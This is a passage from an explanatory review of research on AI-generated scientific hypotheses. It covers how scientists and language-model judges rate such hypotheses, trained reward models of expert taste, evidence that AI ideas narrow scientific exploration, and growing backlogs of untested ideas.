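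Authors also preferred hypotheses close to their own. They rated a hypothesis as more probable and feasible, but less novel, the more it resembled theirs. An author who has tested an idea and found support for it has good reason to think a similar one is true, so this preference comes partly from knowledge and not only from habit.

Senior scientists were slightly less willing than junior scientists to pursue the hypotheses, even when both rated them equally highly. Willingness was 0.16 points lower on the nine-point scale among the most cited scientists in a field than among the least cited. Most of this difference comes from the social sciences, where the drop was about 0.5 points. In biology, which supplied most of the papers, it was about 0.06. The effect is barely noticeable outside the social sciences, although the study's summary describes a general reluctance among senior scientists.

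Social scientists also gave the hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences between fields were small. The researchers suggest this is because the social sciences have many competing theories and no standard answer for a model to reproduce. Scientists in different fields may also use the scale differently.

Willingness to pursue a hypothesis is only a stated intention. Saying yes in a survey is much easier than spending months on an experiment, and the study did not follow up to see which hypotheses anyone pursued.

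### How automated judges compared

The researchers next gave the same rating instructions to three language-model judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. No judge's ratings correlated with the authors' above 0.35 on any criterion, so a judge's ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the authors'.

The automated judges scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas authors gave weak hypotheses very low marks. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference. Bunched scores are a problem for a system that generates hundreds of hypotheses and needs its judge to tell strong ones from weak ones.

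On a sample of 5,000 puzzles, two of the judges also rated the authors' own hypotheses. For novelty, DeepSeek gave the machine hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Scores for feasibility and probability were almost equal. The higher novelty scores for machine hypotheses may be justified, since the human reviewers in the 2024 Stanford study also found machine proposals more novel. But Gemini's gap of 2.3 points on a nine-point scale is far larger than the reviewers' 0.8 on a ten-point scale.

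A simpler task is to say which of two hypotheses the same scientist rated higher. The researchers tested this on 5,000 pairs, leaving out ties. They first derived each judge's choice from its separate scores, and then asked it to compare the two directly:

| Judge | Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | separate scores | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | separate scores | 40% | 48% | 41% |
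| Gemini 2.5 Flash | separate scores | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | direct comparison | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | direct comparison | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | direct comparison | 58% | 60% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%. A judge gets no credit for giving both hypotheses the same score, so one that did this on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 30%. The figures below 50% therefore do not mean that the judges had the order backwards. Asking judges to compare the two hypotheses directly removes ties and raises every figure, but their answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

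Automatic novelty measures did no better than chance. They used new word combinations, embedding distance from the puzzle, or how unexpected the hypothesis was to a language model. Unexpectedness scores were very similar across four models but had almost no relation to what authors found novel. Odd phrasing can raise a hypothesis's score even if a specialist would not find it surprising.

### Novelty scores that depend on the question

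The judges in the author survey are older models, but newer ones have the same trouble judging novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, built a benchmark of 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers. They gave language models the earlier work behind each question and had them write five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions on originality, whether they addressed a research gap, and how far they went beyond the obvious next step.

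The judges agreed in 27% of cases that GPT-5.5's best question was less obvious than the authors' when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the same questions side by side. The comparison also favours GPT-5.5 because the best of its five questions is compared with a single question from the authors.

In 50 cases, two experts made the same comparison without knowing which question was whose:

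| Reader | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but with the judges in only 22% to 40% of cases. The sample was small, with two experts and 50 cases, and the authors' questions had an advantage because they came from highly cited papers and a language model had reconstructed them from the finished work. Even so, a gap between 14% and 82% is too wide to be due to chance.

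The experts complained that the machine questions were narrow and stayed too close to a single earlier paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini how closely each question was tied to its source, it rated the authors' questions as clearly the broadest (0.47 out of 3, against 1.00 to 1.55 for the models, where lower is broader). Gemini could apparently detect the fault when asked about it, but did not account for it when scoring novelty. Embedding similarity did not detect the fault, and placed the authors' questions closer to the earlier papers than the machine questions were.

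A judge can also be far too strict. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* tested ResearchAgent's originality rating with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 as a pass, and the judge failed 98.5% of 400 generated ideas that researchers later published. In the original study, GPT-4 had rated ResearchAgent's own ideas close to the maximum. The two studies rated different ideas, but a scale whose results vary this much between models cannot serve as a fixed standard.

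The judge rejected 338 of 380 disguised copies when the original paper was among the works it could compare against, and still rejected 260 when the original was removed, so its strictness did not come from recognising earlier work. The check from CoI-Agent, which compares an idea with specific retrieved papers, rejected 368 copies with the original available and only 31 without it. It also rejected 3.8% of the later-published ideas. Asking whether a particular paper already contains an idea therefore seems to work much better than asking how original the idea is. In these tests, however, the software only had to pick the right paper from a list of about 20, while in real use it has to find the paper first.

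### Approving flawed methods

Judges also have to notice when an experiment could not test its hypothesis. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, took 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR conference and reduced each to its hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. Conference reviewers had given 458 of the papers low scores for soundness and 641 high ones. Twelve language models then judged the plans, first with an ordinary instruction and then with one to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong:

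| Model | Ordinary: flawed plans rejected | Ordinary: sound plans approved | Strict: flawed plans rejected | Strict: sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |

With the ordinary instruction, the models approved 74% of the flawed plans. The strict instruction mostly made them reject more plans, whether sound or flawed. Their average success rate across the two kinds of plan was 58.9% with the ordinary instruction and 58.2% with the strict one. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 62.7% to 69.3%.

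The reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect disappointing results that no one could have predicted from the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher read each plan, so the study could not measure agreement between researchers.

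The automated judges can detect obviously bad methods. When the researchers altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the judges miss subtler faults, which are the ones a researcher most needs help with.

### Evidence in favour of automated judges

The ResearchAgent study was more encouraging. GPT-4 agreed with an expert about which of two ideas was better at least as often as a second expert did. But some of those ideas drew on far more literature than others, whereas the five hypotheses in the author survey all came from models with the same information. Judges may therefore be adequate at telling a well-informed proposal from a poorly informed one, but bad at choosing among proposals that all look competent.

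Another approach is not to ask for an opinion at all. A language model assigns a probability to every next word, or piece of a word, so software can measure how expected a hypothesis is. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested this on 1,323 papers from ResearchBench. For each paper, the model received the background, the research question and one of 16 candidate hypotheses at a time, only one of which was the published hypothesis. The main score was the average surprise over the words:

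surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the words in the hypothesis. If a three-word hypothesis has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the surprise is (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.53. If the last word's probability were 0.01, the surprise would be 2.30. The software picks the candidate with the lowest surprise. A second version of the score skips the step that turns the model's raw output into probabilities.

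Across seven open models and both versions, the method picked the published hypothesis 33.0% of the time. GPT-5, asked to rank the candidates by plausibility, picked it 16.6% of the time, and guessing would get about 6%. The best of the 14 combinations of model and version reached 53.1%, but the researchers identified it only after trying them all.

That combination used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one of the smallest models in the test. Better reasoning than GPT-5's about chemistry or astronomy is unlikely to explain its result. Wording may explain it, since the background and the published hypothesis come from the same paper and probably share terms that the other candidates lack. The method also favors text to which the model assigns high probability, so it would tend to rank a surprising but correct hypothesis low.

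### A model trained on the authors' ratings

Bao and colleagues also used their ratings to train a judge. A reward model is a language model trained to give higher scores to whatever people prefer, and developers often use one to train chatbots. The researchers started from Qwen3-14B, an open model, and turned each scientist's ratings into pairs in which one hypothesis beat another. They trained it on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns paired comparisons into scores, with an adjustment for how strong the preference was. For each pair, training reduces the loss

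loss = −log σ(Δ − λm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Δ is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other one, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap matters. If Δ is 1, the loss without the adjustment is −log σ(1) = 0.31. If the scientist's ratings were two points apart and λ is 0.1, the loss rises to −log σ(1 − 0.1 × 2) = −log σ(0.8) = 0.37. To reach the same loss, the model therefore has to separate two hypotheses further when the scientist rated them further apart.

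A single model for all four fields matched the scientist's preference in 62% to 63% of pairs for novelty, 57% to 66% for feasibility and 64% to 68% for probability, depending on the field. These pairs came from scientists who were not in its training data. A version trained only on biology reached 69% for novelty in biology. The best ready-made reward models scored close to 50%.

The researchers say that their models exceed the agreement between reviewers, which they put at 61% based on 26,731 conference submissions. They took pairs of papers and counted how often, for example, the first-listed and second-listed reviewers scored the same paper higher.

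The 61% figure is a low bar because the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers. A harsh reviewer for one and a lenient reviewer for the other could reverse their order regardless of quality. The reward model's test pairs didn't have this noise, since one scientist had rated both hypotheses in each pair. The researchers acknowledge that human agreement could exceed 61%.

The comparison also mixes two tasks, since the reviewers scored finished papers, mostly in computer science, while the model predicted ratings of short hypotheses, mostly in biology and medicine. Even if the comparison is fair, the claim does not hold for feasibility in biology or chemistry, where the general model scored 57% and 59%, both below 61%. o4-mini Deep Research, with no special training, matched the scientists' novelty preferences in 61% of pairs when it compared the hypotheses directly. Training therefore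 added little on that criterion, though the trained model's choices do not depend on the wording of the question.

Part of the reward model's accuracy may come from measuring how closely each hypothesis resembles the scientist's own, which its input included to represent that person's point of view. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and less novel, so resemblance alone could predict many of their preferences. The embedding baseline does not rule this out, because it compared each hypothesis with the puzzle rather than with the scientist's own hypothesis.

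A fair test would have two experts rate the same hypotheses and compare how closely they agree with each other to how closely the model agrees with them. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that the reward model predicts a scientist's preferences better than existing automatic scores do, and modestly better than a good language model that compares two hypotheses directly.

### Predicting taste and predicting truth

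The "probability" ratings record what authors believed, and no experiment checked them. A model that matches these ratings 67% of the time has learned which hypothesis a scientist would think more likely to be true, but how often the scientist would be right depends on the scientist.

Suppose scientists comparing a true hypothesis with a false one pick the true one 70% of the time, and the model matches their choice 67% of the time, whether or not they are right. The model then picks the true hypothesis 57% of the time, either because both are right (0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47) or because the scientists are wrong and the model disagrees with them (0.30 × 0.33 = 0.10). It could beat 57% if it disagreed with them mainly when they were wrong, but nothing in its training encourages that. If the scientists did no better than chance, neither would the model.

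Nobody knows the real figure for scientists. The Stanford studies suggest it may be low for new methods, since reviewers' scores for a proposal had almost no relation to the scores for the finished project. Authors judging their own subject may do better.

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) suggests scoring generated research by predicting its review scores and citation counts. These measures also reflect how other scientists receive the work rather than whether it is correct. A wrong hypothesis can collect many citations, some of them from papers that refute it.

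Taste still matters because scientists choose which hypotheses to test. A model of expert taste could save a laboratory from reading hundreds of hypotheses it would never pursue. But Bao and colleagues warn that such models record current taste and will need updating as fields change. They also found that scientists tend to prefer probable and familiar ideas, so a filter trained on their probability ratings would likely discard some of the unusual hypotheses people hope AI will find.

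## Breadth of generated ideas and the backlog of untested ones (2026)

AI-generated hypotheses can have drawbacks for a field even when each one is good. Many laboratories using similar systems may all get similar suggestions. Each laboratory can also run only a limited number of experiments, so extra hypotheses may remain untested for some time.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

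### 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI-generated ideas with human papers in 12 fields. They grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. They then drew sets of five related papers from these areas, all published between 2020 and 2025, and gave the titles and abstracts to five AI systems.

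The simplest system asked a language model for one new idea in a single step. The others were ResearchAgent, the idea-writing stage of The AI Scientist, Agent Laboratory (in which a simulated postdoc and PhD student discuss a plan) and a copy of Co-Scientist that Tang and Yang built from its published description. These four could search for papers that were available when the starting papers came out. Each system ran with five language models, and 232,800 runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

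A language model then summarised every idea and every human paper as a research question and a method, and the researchers computed embeddings of these summaries. They used four measures:

- Breadth is the average distance between two ideas in the same area, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Three ideas that lie 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 apart have a breadth of 0.6.
- Distance from the starting papers is how far an idea lies from the average of the five papers' vectors.
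- Coverage of next year's topics is the share of a field's most frequent keywords in the following year (the top 10%) that also appear among the ideas' keywords.
- The citation score is the average for the 20 human papers closest to an idea, with each paper's citations adjusted for its area and year.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Which human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | the starting papers |
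| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | later papers that cite a starting paper |
| Coverage of next year's topics | 28.5% | 36.5% | later papers that cite a starting paper |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | later papers that cite a starting paper |

The AI ideas scored lower on all four measures. Mathematics was the only field where they were not narrower than the human papers, and the only one where the difference in citation scores could be due to chance.

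Using several systems would not broaden the range of ideas much. Two ideas from different systems were 0.572 apart on average, and two from different models were 0.570 apart, which is still closer than human papers were to each other.

One set of starting papers on neural networks that learn from graphs included one each on random walks, a polynomial form of attention, standard graph networks and predicting how labels relate to each other. ResearchAgent proposed "PolyWalk-LR", which combines all four. Co-Scientist's proposal also combined random walks, polynomials, standard graph networks and label relations.

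Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. A method counted as new if it was absent from those five papers, even if it had been standard elsewhere for years. New questions were more common in sociology and business.

### Weak points in the comparison

Researchers have usually read for years and may have their own data, whereas each system started with five titles and abstracts. Tang and Yang also left ResearchAgent's entity list empty, although Baek and colleagues had added it to bring in concepts from other specialties. The results may therefore understate how much the full ResearchAgent's ideas differ from its starting papers.

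Four of the five models are small and open, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, is a large commercial model and accounts for 1% of the runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Model size probably does not explain the narrow range of ideas, though, because GPT-5.4's ideas had the lowest breadth of any model's (0.518, against 0.585 for human papers). They did lie close to papers cited about as often as the later human work.

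The human figure for distance is probably too high to use as a standard. It comes from later papers that cite at least one of the five starting papers, and authors cite papers for many reasons. A wastewater study might cite a statistics paper just for a formula, and it would then count as far from that paper without having explored anything new in statistics.

Coverage of the following year's topics measures how well ideas match what people went on to study. Tao and colleagues found that more original hypotheses matched fewer later papers, so low coverage is not always a fault. Coverage also seems to depend on the number of ideas, since even the human papers in the small GPT-5.4 sample covered only 14.2% of the following year's topics.

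The citation score is the weakest of the four measures. Tang and Yang tested it on human papers and found a correlation of 0.155 between a paper's own citations and those of its neighbours, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The comparison also uses neighbours' citations for AI ideas but actual citations for human papers. The overall AI score of 0.387 is lower than the score of any of the five systems (0.411 to 0.427), although an average would normally fall within that range.

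The breadth result is the most convincing, because the researchers measured ideas and papers in the same way. The AI ideas were also closer together on a second version of the measure, the distance from the centre of each area (0.340, against 0.362 for the papers). But the difference is modest, and nobody has shown what a 7.5% drop in average embedding distance means for a field. Embedding distance also partly reflects wording, as it does in SciMON's novelty check.

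### Ways to widen the search

The choice of question may affect the breadth of ideas more than the choice of model. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, reasoning models produced hypotheses about as diverse as the authors' own, but every model was given a puzzle that a scientist had already chosen. Tang and Yang's systems had to choose their own questions, and mostly kept those of the papers they started from.

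Xu and colleagues, who gave models less information about a task, measured how often a system repeats itself:

originality = 1 − log g / log n

An idea's score depends on the total number of proposals and falls as more of them express the same idea. Among 112 proposals, an idea that occurs once scores 1 and an idea that occurs four times scores 0.71. Vague task descriptions averaged 0.955. Prompts that told models to reason by analogy averaged 0.914, and prompts that told them to search other fields averaged 0.871, although both were meant to increase variety.

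Withholding information seems to produce more varied methods than asking for variety does. But the experiment used 12 tasks chosen in advance, so it does not show whether withholding information would also produce new questions.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a tension between well-grounded hypotheses and new ones. Agents tuned for caution can drift towards known ideas, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to make mistakes.

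### AI use in 41 million papers

Published research also shows evidence of narrowing. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% smaller than research that did not.

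This evidence is much more extensive than Tang and Yang's, and it concerns research that people carried out. But the papers go back decades, and language models that write hypotheses have existed only since about 2023, so most of the AI in these papers did other work, such as classifying images or predicting measurements. Physics World reports that AI tools appear to draw research towards areas rich in data. That is a different cause from a language model staying close to the papers it has read.

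The study also cannot easily separate the effect of AI from the choices of the people who adopt it, because scientists in fields with plenty of data have more reason to use AI. It can still show that a tool may help individual careers while the field as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Hypothesis generators might have the same effect, but the study did not test them.

Hao and colleagues suggest building AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data, instead of only analysing the data that already exist.

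### More hypotheses than experiments

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

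These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey cannot show that AI caused the change. Losing a technician, for example, would also lengthen a laboratory's queue. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited participants through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

A longer queue also doesn't show that the hypotheses in it are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he suspected many were worth considering, but that the study did not look at their quality.

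Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week.

The value of a longer list of hypotheses depends on how well a laboratory can choose from it. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in ten is true. If it picks at random, it finds one true hypothesis a month on average, whether it has 50 to choose from or 5,000. Now suppose a judge first sorts the list, keeping 60% of the true hypotheses and 40% of the false ones. Of every 100 hypotheses, 6 true and 36 false ones remain, so ten tests find 1.4 true ones on average. A judge that kept 90% of the true ones and only 10% of the false ones would raise this to 5. With either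 judge, a list ten times as long would not improve the result.

### Where tests are cheap

Fields differ in how quickly they can work through a backlog. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that theoretical subjects may therefore speed up sooner than others, and that progress elsewhere will depend on how well each field removes its own bottlenecks. In medicine, for example, software that matches patients to clinical trials might speed up recruitment.

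Even in mathematics, people still have to understand the results. In *Conjecture Machines*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can review them.

Google DeepMind describes a widening gap in most other disciplines between the ideas that agents produce and the ability to test them. The company has an interest in this argument because it builds hypothesis generators and is investing in automated laboratories, but the survey's results and the experience of people outside the company also support it. James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated research systems, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

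Some experiments do suit automation. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese article about the survey, describes a laboratory at Northwestern University that received $20 million from the US National Science Foundation. Scientists elsewhere will be able to request proteins with a particular function, and the laboratory plans to make and measure more than 300,000 proteins in four years.

A robot cannot make cells grow faster, though, and some experiments can be run only at certain times of year. In the invented town where people sleep less in June, researchers have to wait until June to test an explanation. If they could run only one trial a year, testing ten hypotheses would take ten years.

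Google DeepMind recommends that governments pay for more experimental facilities and open existing ones to researchers who want to test computer-generated hypotheses. It has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money for experiments.

### Choosing what to test

A shortage of tests may narrow research. More than six in ten scientists in the survey said AI had broadened their field of view or made their research more ambitious, according to DeepTech深科技. Yet nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and fewer than 30% said it had made them more willing to take risks. Projects with plenty of data and a clear measure of success are easier to finish, which makes them attractive to someone with a long queue of untested ideas.

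But similar projects tend to fail together. If a laboratory tests ten unrelated hypotheses that each have a 10% chance of being true, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one that is. If all ten depend on one mechanism that has a 10% chance of being real, the chance of any success is at most 10%. The narrowness that Tang and Yang measured would therefore matter most to laboratories that can run only a few experiments.

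Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but said the hard part is deciding what to optimise. For example, one hypothesis might take a month to test, with a 50% chance of being true and a value of 1 unit if it is. Another might take a year, with a 5% chance and a value of 200. The long project looks better, with an expected value per month of 200 × 0.05 / 12 = 0.83 against 0.5 for the short one. If its chance of success is really 2%, the figure falls to 0.33, below the short project's. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% one by reading a proposal, and the value of 200 is an even rougher guess.

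The value may also take decades to show. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a cell's instructions for making a protein, so doctors could in principle use it to make a patient's own cells produce a vaccine or a drug. But mRNA made in a laboratory set off inflammation. In 2005, Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and colleagues published tests of the hypothesis that this happened because laboratory-made RNA lacks chemical modifications common in the RNA of human cells. When they built RNA with modified components, immune cells barely reacted to it.

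Experiments on cells were enough to support the hypothesis, but its usefulness became clear only much later. The paper attracted little attention when it was published. Fifteen years later, the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19 both used modified mRNA, and Karikó and Weissman received the Nobel Prize in 2023.

A benchmark that compares hypotheses with the next year's popular topics would probably have counted the modified mRNA hypothesis as a miss. People remember modified mRNA because it succeeded, but most ideas that attract little attention in their first years never become important. Early neglect is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but a poor basis for a final score. Properly measuring the usefulness of today's hypothesis generators would require storing their suggestions now, including untested ones, and reviewing them in the 2040s.
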